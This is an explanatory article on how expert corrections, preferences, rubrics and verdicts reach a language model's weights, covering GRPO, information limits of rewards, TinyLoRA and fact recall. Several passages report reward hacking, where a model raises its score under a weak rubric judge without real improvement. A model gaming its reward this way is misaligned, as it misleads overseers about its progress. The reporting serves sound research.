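# What expert feedback teaches a language model: facts, sources, presentation or general patterns

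## From expert judgement to changed weights

A large language model is a program that continues text one word-fragment (a token) at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that determine which continuation is likely, and training sets those numbers. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust it using judgements of its answers. Some of those judgements come from doctors, lawyers, historians and other people who know the subject. Expert feedback means any such judgement that a developer uses in training, whether it is a preference between two answers, a score, a checklist, a comment or a corrected answer. Its effect on the weights is hard to see because one judgement usually concerns several things at once.

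In an invented example, a user asks a model when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly reached lands outside Europe between them. The model answers 1493, cites a school textbook and writes six paragraphs. A historian reviews the answer and has three objections. The two crowns signed the treaty in June 1494 (1493 is the year of the papal bulls that preceded it), the model should have cited the treaty itself, and two sentences would have been enough.

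Training on this review might teach the model a fact, in this case the date 1494. A fact is a claim about the world that is true or false however the model words it. Training might instead change the model's sources, the documents it cites to support its claims, so that it cites the treaty and not a textbook. It might change presentation, which covers the length, layout, tone and order of an answer but not its claims, so that the model writes less. Or it might teach a general pattern such as "check dates against primary documents", a rule of behaviour that the model learns from some cases and applies to cases outside its training.

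These four kinds of learning partly overlap. A model that cites the treaty whenever someone asks about Tordesillas has learned one citation, but if it also does this for Utrecht and Westphalia, it has learned a general pattern about sources. Any of the four could explain a better answer to the original question, so telling them apart requires testing the model on questions the historian never reviewed.

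### A correction in the conversation

Suppose the historian just types the correction into the chat. The next reply will probably give 1494, but the model's weights don't change, because they stay fixed while it answers. Lambert makes this point in passing in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, when discussing extra computation at this stage. The correction is now part of the context, the text that the model reads before it writes, and it is gone in a new conversation. An application can make the model seem to remember by saving notes and pasting them into later chats, but this also works through the context.

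To get the correction into the weights, the developer has to collect it, select it and run further training, and users then see the result in a later version of the model. Developers of consumer products collect such material. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and the company may train on it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that from 25 September 2025 Anthropic could train on chats unless the user switched this off, and could still process content that users had sent as feedback. Because these policies only permit training, a user cannot learn from them whether a particular correction ever entered a training run.

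### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of text from the web, books and code. Lambert says this usually takes 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Most of what a model can state about the fifteenth century comes from this stage. But a pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1 that is prompted with the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida.

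In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with good answers and learns to reproduce each answer token by token. In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts. A person, program or second model gives each rollout a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this sequence standard in 2022, with roughly 10,000 example answers and 100,000 comparisons by Lambert's count. Later recipes repeat and interleave the stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025): supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more supervised fine-tuning (partly on selected outputs of the model) and more reinforcement learning. The related model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no example answers.

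Lambert's intuition is that pretraining sets a ceiling on a model's abilities and later training moves the model closer to it. He leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already had or also adds new ones. If the ceiling were strict, the historian could help the model produce 1494 only if the model had already learned it in pretraining.

### Four routes from the expert to the weights

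The most direct route is a corrected answer. The historian rewrites the response in two sentences, with the right year and a reference to the treaty, and supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^*_t$ is token number $t$ of the historian's answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token after the ones before it. The date is literally in the training material. So are the citation, the brevity and the historian's turns of phrase, and the sum gives every token equal weight. Nothing marks the year as the point of the exercise.

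More often the expert only compares. The historian reads two answers and picks one, sometimes on a scale with several degrees of preference. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale of this kind that researchers then reduced to a binary signal for training. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores answers in the humans' place. Its scores $r$ have to fit

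$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitted reward model then scores the rollouts.

The correct date can be lost in this process. As Lambert points out, a preferred answer only has to be better than its rival, and both can be wrong. For example, a crisp "1493" with a reference to the treaty may well beat a rambling "1492". The people who compare answers don't always check them, either. An older Interconnects essay, *How RLHF actually works*, whose author had labelled such pairs himself, reported that at most a subset of preference data was fact-checked and that labellers went by gut feeling on the dates of events. A historian hired to compare answers should do better, but her choice would still be one bit of information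 with no reason attached. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but this adds no information to the pairs.

A verdict of right or wrong can serve directly as the reward. For *DeepSeek-R1*, programs checked final answers to maths problems against known solutions and ran code against tests. The treaty date would suit this method well. An answer of 1494 would earn 1 and any other answer 0, regardless of citation or length. The historian would not read the rollouts, because there are too many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, or about 5.3 million answers. Instead, the expert writes the correct answer once, in an answer key, and a program checks each rollout against it.

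Where an answer key would not work, developers use a rubric, a checklist of criteria for one question. The historian's rubric might require an answer to give the year 1494, cite the text of the treaty and stay under sixty words. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and code combines the marks into one reward, usually a weighted average. The judge's instructions can be simple. With the template in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the judge marks each criterion true or false and writes one sentence of explanation.

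This can take very little expert time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite users' questions for a document search. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades along four lines, which became the scoring criteria: whether the rewrite kept the user's meaning, kept names and numbers, became more specific and stayed well formed. After checking a judge model against expert grades, the team used it to score every rollout and combined its score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. This method passed the experts' four criteria to the model, but not their knowledge of any single question. In other projects, no expert writes the checklist. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language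 models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from reference answers, because human-written rubrics in medicine and science were scarce.

### The update

However the reward comes about, it enters the weights through much the same step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts supervised fine-tuning and the common reinforcement-learning methods into one formula, here with simplified symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].$$

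Here $q$ is a question, $o$ an answer and $|o|$ its length in tokens. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more probable. The coefficient $A$, called the advantage in reinforcement learning, sets the size of the step, and a negative $A$ reverses its direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the historian supplies the answer and $A$ is always 1, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the answer and the historian's judgement affects the update only through $A$. The reward therefore can't reinforce 1494 if no rollout contains it.

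*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a widely used way to compute $A$. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If the model answers the Tordesillas question eight times and three answers give 1494, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each correct answer then gets $A = 1.29$ and each wrong one gets $A = -0.77$. Training makes the three correct answers more likely and the five wrong ones less likely.

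Every token in an answer shares that answer's $A$. If the three correct answers also happen to be the short ones, training reinforces brevity as much as the correct year, and we can't separate the two from this group alone. Across thousands of questions, features that reliably accompany a high reward should be reinforced more than those that accompany it by chance, but those reliable features can include layout as well as facts. In a small rubric-trained run in *Autorubric* (2026), the model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria stayed unmet.

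Now let all eight answers say 1493. Every reward equals the mean, every $A$ is zero, and the question contributes nothing, however certain the historian is. The same happens if all eight say 1494. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version for right-or-wrong rewards. With $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the update for a question is the average direction of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This factor is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. (Many set-ups also include a penalty that holds the model close to an earlier copy of itself. It can still act on a unanimous group, but it carries nothing from the expert.)

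Unanimous groups are common. If the model gets a question right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bansal and colleagues calculate this as 43% for a success rate of one in ten and groups of eight. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model of about a billion parameters solved 0.08% of school maths problems under one prompt, so that 99.4% of groups would have been entirely wrong. A different prompt with the same weights raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then carried a signal for reinforcement learning.

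Developers have several ways round the problem. DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples others. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that derives an advantage from the model's uncertainty at each token, even when all rewards agree. A graded reward also helps, because wrong answers can differ in how wrong they are. The blended reward of Bansal and colleagues varied within 44% of groups, against 6.5% for a binary one, though this still left more than half the groups without a signal. Larger groups may turn up a rare 1494 that eight attempts missed, whereas graded rewards and uncertainty signals can only re-rank what the model did write.

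### Errors between the expert and the weights

Most expert judgement reaches the weights through a reward model or an automated judge, and the update treats the resulting score as correct. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges this for the whole family of methods, and adds that human labels contain errors too, with about 20% wrong in PRM800K, a maths dataset carefully labelled by well-trained annotators. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), research on rubrics has concentrated on better criteria and has treated the judge as a fixed detail, usually a single model.

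DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it was concerned about reward hacking, where the reward rises without the improvement it should measure. For general questions, it used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs judged by another language model. However, *DeepSeek-R1* reports using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

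Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured most directly how a judge's errors are passed on in training, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps, they had a panel of three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

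The panel is also made up of AI judges, so these figures show disagreement between AI judges and only indirectly show error relative to experts. But scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, followed the same pattern. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The most common mistake, about a third of the cases, was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. A judge that makes this mistake would pass an answer on "gives the date and cites the treaty" for the date alone, so training would not reward the model for adding the citation.

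## How much information a reward carries

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and every reward agrees with the historian. The model still gets only one number per answer, and this limits how much it can learn. Information theory measures the limit in bits. An outcome of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the toss of a fair coin carries one bit and a nearly certain outcome carries almost none. The average over all possible outcomes is called the entropy. For a reward $R$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the entropy is

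$$H(R) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It reaches its maximum of one bit when the model is right half the time.

### A limit on what verdicts can teach

A rollout can run to thousands of tokens, but the model generated them all with the weights it already had, so they hold no new information about which answer is right until the rollout is scored. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the model answers a question $k$ times, the rewards provide at most $k \cdot H(R)$ bits about the task, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of a single reward. If the reward only marks an answer right or wrong, the limit is $k$ bits.

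The derivation in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* starts from the update for one rollout, $G = A \cdot S$, the advantage times the gradient $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$. Imagine that two historians with different answer keys score the same rollout. $S$ is identical in both cases, because it depends only on the model and the text, and only $A$ can differ. Multiplying the two together can't add information about the answer key, so

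$$I(G; F \mid \text{history}) \le H(A),$$

where $F$ is the historian's scoring rule and $I$ is the number of bits that the update reveals about it. GRPO computes the advantages in a group from that group's rewards, so $k$ rollouts cannot reveal more than $k$ rewards do.

This bound doesn't depend on the size of the model. In a discussion collected in *sft v rl* (2025), Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora debated whether an update with thousands of coordinates might carry more information than the single reward used to compute it. The derivation above implies that it doesn't, because the model could have computed the long vector without any expert.

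For eight rollouts of one question, the limits work out as follows:

| Chance that a rollout is right | Average bits per verdict | Bits from eight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 0.00017 |

Learning a new fact can take far more information than one reward carries. Suppose the historian asks who witnessed a minor treaty, and the model assigns equal probability to a million names. Identifying the right one takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. If the model guesses a name and is told that it is wrong, 999,999 names remain, and the verdict has carried about 0.0000014 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sampled each question 16 times per step. Even if every verdict carried a full bit, which would require a model that already gives the right name half the time, one step would supply at most 16 bits about that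 question.

Rishabh Agarwal objected, also in *sft v rl*, that confirming a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten success. He is right about a single confirmation, which carries 20 bits in the first case and 3.3 in the second. But entropy is an average over all outcomes, and the model would need about a million guesses to get the 20-bit confirmation.

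The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* supports this arithmetic with a small experiment of 60 training runs, in which a model had to memorise a random value between 1 and $N$. The theory predicts that a model that sees the value needs a fixed number of attempts, while a model told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number proportional to $N$. The blogger reports that the runs matched this prediction. The kind of yes-or-no feedback matters. With "too high" or "too low", a learner could halve the range at each guess and find one value in a million after about twenty guesses, but a verdict on a single name does not allow this halving.

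A written correction supplies the whole answer at once, whereas a verdict can only select an answer that the model has already written. If the historian writes the witness's name and the developer uses it for supervised fine-tuning, the name's tokens contribute about 20 bits to the training loss, and training directly raises the probability of that name. This doesn't settle how many repetitions the model needs to retain the name.

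Expertise doesn't change this, because it makes the verdict more accurate without making it longer. At the same 10% success rate, eight verdicts from a historian who never errs carry about 3.8 bits about which answers are right, while eight from a careless judge who gets one in five wrong at random carry about 0.84. The careless judge's rewards have higher entropy, at 0.83 bits each instead of 0.47, because the errors make them harder to predict. So $k \cdot H(R)$ is only an upper bound on the information about which answers are right, and with a bad judge much of it can be noise.

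The ceiling applies to the usual training method, in which a single score scales the update for a whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that other algorithms might extract far more information, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe next. Susan Zhang noted in the same online discussion that the information can grow with the length of the answer if the developer scores every step or token. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general framework, in which a system learns from observations and computes its reward from them. In one of the paper's examples, the observation is a written reply from another person, which can carry much more information than a score. Pages from a search tool that are included in a rollout can also carry more, since the model did not write them.

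### Few bits, large effects

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the entire run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. At the same rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Ordinary text carries about one bit per token for a language model, while a rollout of a few thousand tokens yields at most one bit in total, so reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised fine-tuning.

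The essay *bits per sample* uses this to explain why reinforcement learning should need a lot of computation. Its efficiency is samples per unit of computation multiplied by bits per sample, and both are low. Yet reinforcement learning often improves a model within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explicitly speculative explanation. The few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the many bits in supervised training concern incidental matters, such as which word comes next in the middle of a sentence.

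Morris and colleagues similarly argue that, over many rollouts, the reward separates useful features from incidental ones, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning has to learn both. From the historian's correction, such a model has to learn 20 bits for the name plus however many it takes to reproduce her phrasing.

When a model is fine-tuned on its own successful answers, the only outside information is which answers passed, because the model wrote the answers itself. Reinforcement learning draws on the same verdicts. The essay reports that this kind of fine-tuning works less well than reinforcement learning, and treats the result as a puzzle because fine-tuning has a loss on every token. That reasoning calls for some caution, since the amount of information about the task can't explain the difference between the two methods.

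According to the essay, the main limitation is that reinforcement learning can succeed when the required change from the base model is only a few bits, but could not teach a language from scratch. On this account, developers first need to train the model on relevant text to bring it close enough for rewards to work.

### Training thirteen parameters

If a reward carries few bits, a small update should be able to hold what the model learned from it. Morris and colleagues tested how small. They started from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a much smaller add-on, called an adapter. For a model with 8 billion weights, even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has about 3 million parameters. Their version, TinyLoRA, replaces each frozen matrix $W$ with

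$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ and describe its strongest directions. The main experiments kept two of these directions. The $P_i$ are random matrices. Training leaves all of these matrices fixed and adjusts only the numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$. Many matrices in the network can share these numbers, so the smallest possible adapter has a single trainable number that shifts weights throughout the model.

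The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems. They used GRPO with four rollouts per problem, an exact-match reward and three passes through the data. With 13 trained parameters, stored in 26 bytes, the model reached 91% with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with a million or more parameters.

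The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two different starting scores. In the text, the untrained model scores 76%, and training 13 parameters adds 15 percentage points. The main results table lists what appears to be the same model at 88.2% before training and 91.8% after, a gain of 3.6 points. In that table, 76.0% is the starting score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the text may have used the wrong model's score. A different prompt or scoring method may also account for the gap, since the models in the table were trained on harder problems and their starting scores came from an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues. Morris and colleagues don't explain the difference.

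The model's starting score matters most for the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters gained seven points if the model started at 76%, but made it worse if it started at 88.2% under the same test conditions. Reinforcement learning scores eight points higher than supervised fine-tuning in either case. The starting score also doesn't change the result that a tiny adapter can match full training on this test, since the table gives 91.7% for training all the weights.

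The gains are larger on harder tests. The 7B model's average score across all six tests in the table rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full training. Thirteen parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training, although the starting and full-training scores again come from Zeng and colleagues. For the 3B model, 16 parameters produced less than a third of the improvement.

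Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each can hold at most 208 bits. That is enough to pick out about ten names from a list of a million, so the adapter cannot contain the answers to thousands of maths problems or much new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. They didn't test this directly, but it fits their finding that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

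However, their comparison doesn't isolate the amount of information, because supervised fine-tuning used solutions written by others, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. The team acknowledges that fine-tuning on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Their results also come only from mathematics.

Later work extends the finding to other subjects. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes TinyLoRA adapters of a few kilobytes that improved a 4-billion-parameter model's performance in maths, programming, database queries and general knowledge, the last with 439,000 questions from medical, legal and other tests. The aim was to prove a minimum accuracy on new questions from the same source. The proof needs a very small update, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable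 Rewards* (2026) explains that ordinary LoRA is not small enough. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the untrained model's score.

A four-kilobyte adapter, for example, would have about 0.07 bits for each general-knowledge question, far too little to memorise the answers one by one. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, though, so the model only has to select from the options given. The small adapters also did not learn from rewards alone. The team first trained a larger adapter by reinforcement learning, then used its token-by-token predictions to train the small one. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy fell by about 15% on average, which suggests that a few kilobytes could hold the result of the training but that rewards alone were a poor way to find it.

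### How many weights change

Most developers who use reinforcement learning don't restrict it to 13 parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 5–30% of the weights had changed in most cases. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%. The team then repeated two reinforcement learning runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to the originals and did at least as well on the tests.

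These figures depend heavily on how a computer stores the weights. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value is lost to rounding. Developers use low learning rates (small steps) for reinforcement learning, so many changes stay below this threshold, even though almost every weight receives a gradient.

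In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect again with a method suited to this format. They found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, against 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. In two models trained on maths from the same base, 68.3% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when the team raised the learning rate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights also grows during training.

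The number and location of the changed weights reveal little about what a model learned. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer they examined, the changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The location seems to depend partly on the starting model, regardless of the training data. TinyLoRA can change every weight in the matrices it adapts while storing only 26 bytes of new information.

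Estimates of how much a model can store support the same point. Using artificial facts, such as a country and its capital, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both this figure and a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models reach these limits only after long training, and actual learning can fall well short of them. The 2026 paper also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

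In the survey by Mukherjee and colleagues, training left 68.5% of the weights in one 7-billion-parameter maths model unchanged, so about 2.2 billion changed. At the lower figure of 2 bits per weight, these could in principle hold 4.4 billion bits, or 220 million names at 20 bits each. Even a sparse update therefore has ample room for facts. The reward is the tighter limit, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

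Pretraining, by contrast, may have supplied GPT-4 with around five times as much information as it could store. This assumes one bit per training token and 2 bits of storage per parameter, and uses a rough estimate of about a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

A small update is therefore better explained by redirection, in which training steers the model towards things it could already do, than by the storage of many new facts. This inference is strongest for adapters with a hard limit on how much information they can hold. If 26 bytes of new information lead to thousands of new correct answers, most of what the model needed for them must have been in the original weights or in the questions. But those 26 bytes could still include a few new facts, and the historian may care about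 only one. TinyLoRA's success shows that most of the measured gain doesn't require learning more than this, but an unrestricted run may also learn other things. Large updates are no easier to interpret, because a higher learning rate changes more weights without adding any verdicts. Researchers therefore have to question the model to find out what it learned.

### From a written critique to one number

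The historian's review of the Tordesillas answer contained much more than a score. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of such a review they keep.

At one end, the developer trains the model on the question, the critique and the revised answer together, so the model can connect "cite the treaty itself" with the resulting change. Some early projects dropped the critique and trained only on the revised answer. This keeps the year 1494 and the new citation but loses the reasons, and the model can't learn which changes to its first answer mattered to the historian.

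Methods that use feedback as a filter come next in the order. The model writes several answers, and the developer keeps those that meet the historian's standards and fine-tunes the model on them. The training data no longer includes the historian's own words, so it contains 1494 only if the model wrote it in an answer that was kept.

With step-by-step scoring, an annotator marks each part of an answer as good or bad. The training signal then shows where the mistake is, but not what should replace it. The sentence with the wrong date gets a low score, but the signal doesn't include the correct date, 1494. The signal carries the least information when the developer reduces the review to a comparison or one overall score, because it then no longer shows where the mistake is.

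Tayal and colleagues rank these methods by how much language they preserve, but ranking them by bits gives a slightly different order. Filtered answers contain a lot of text, but the model wrote it. If the filter is a verdict on the final answer, it supplies at most one bit per answer, whereas marks on ten steps could supply up to ten. Step scores can therefore carry more of the expert's judgement than filtered answers, even though they contain no words.

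Rubrics lose information when code combines the marks into one score. Ten yes-or-no marks can carry ten bits if they stay separate. If each criterion counts equally, their average has only eleven possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits. An answer that gets only the year wrong scores the same as one that gets only the source wrong, so GRPO gives both the same advantage.

Developers have good reasons to accept some of this loss. Scores are easy to collect in large numbers, particularly when a language model produces them, and critiques contain incidental wording that developers may not want the model to learn. Models trained on written critiques may also learn to follow incorrect ones. It is still unclear how much useful information each reduction removes. Tayal and colleagues suggest measuring this loss with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that describes how far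 a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy.

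## Facts the model already holds

Rewards carry too few bits to teach a model many facts, so when training on them improves factual answers considerably, the model probably had most of the facts already. For example, a model might usually answer 1493 when the correct date is 1494. If its weights already contain 1494, marking its answers right or wrong only has to make that date the more likely answer. Otherwise, the historian has to supply it. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases, so researchers need a way to tell them apart.

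### Encoding and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate two conditions for a correct answer. The model has to encode the fact in its weights and recall it when asked. Companies keep the weights of most leading models secret, so the team measured both conditions through the models' answers.

The tests use 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking a subject to an object, such as the band Oasis to the club where it played its first show. The test for encoding recreates the conditions of pretraining. The model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the object appears, typically about 100 words, and has to complete the sentence. A second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. In the test for recall, the model doesn't see the passage. It answers two direct questions, which ask for the object in different wordings,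 and two reverse questions, which give the object and ask for the subject.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a second language model graded the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is $g(q) = c_q/(c_q+i_q)$. With $E_f$ for the two encoding tasks and $Q_f$ for the four questions about a fact $f$, the definitions are

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

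One success with the passage is enough to show that the model stored the fact, but the model counts as knowing it only if it usually answers all four questions correctly. The team ran the recall test with and without thinking, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. They left thinking out of the encoding test because a model might use it to work out a fact it had not stored.

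Based on these results, each fact falls into one of five knowledge profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for two leading models from 2025 and an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither stored nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure: stored, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
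| Direct recall: stored and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking: stored, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding: not stored, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Larger models mainly store more facts. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

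The size of the recall problem depends partly on how recall is defined, since failing one reverse question can make the whole fact count as not recalled. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions alone and 74% on reverse ones. A historian who asks only direct questions would see fewer recall failures than the headline range suggests. The encoding test also allows some educated guessing, because a 100-word passage narrows down the answer, although the team tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

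The difference between storing a fact and being able to recall it is clearest for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

However, even an obscure Wikipedia page is a favourable case, because developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other collections of text. A model that encodes 95% of these facts may encode far fewer of those in a regional archive or a specialist journal, where an expert's corrections would matter most. The team's procedure could in principle run on such sources.

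Some specialist knowledge also has a structure that affects recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes how a model can store a fact but fail to recall it, and how it can get to the fact step by step. To find a medical code, for example, the model can first recall the chapter of the coding system, then the category, then the code. Feedback that teaches these steps could help with many codes, including ones no expert has reviewed.

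### Why reasoning helps

With thinking, the thinking-trained models in the Wikipedia test recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising because questions such as where Oasis first played don't require multi-step reasoning.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause in three models whose reasoning users can switch on and off. Their measure was pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a question that the model gets right with probability $p$ on each attempt,

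$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score for a set of questions is the average. At $k=1$ it is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$ it shows which answers the model can produce at all, however rarely.

With reasoning on, pass@k was higher for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often kept widening as k increased to the limit of 100 samples. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed as k increased. Reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although the complex set was small.

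Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from additional computation. The team replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as a book's author. Normal reasoning reached about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions. Using the sentence once helped less than repeating it, and accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified fell when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

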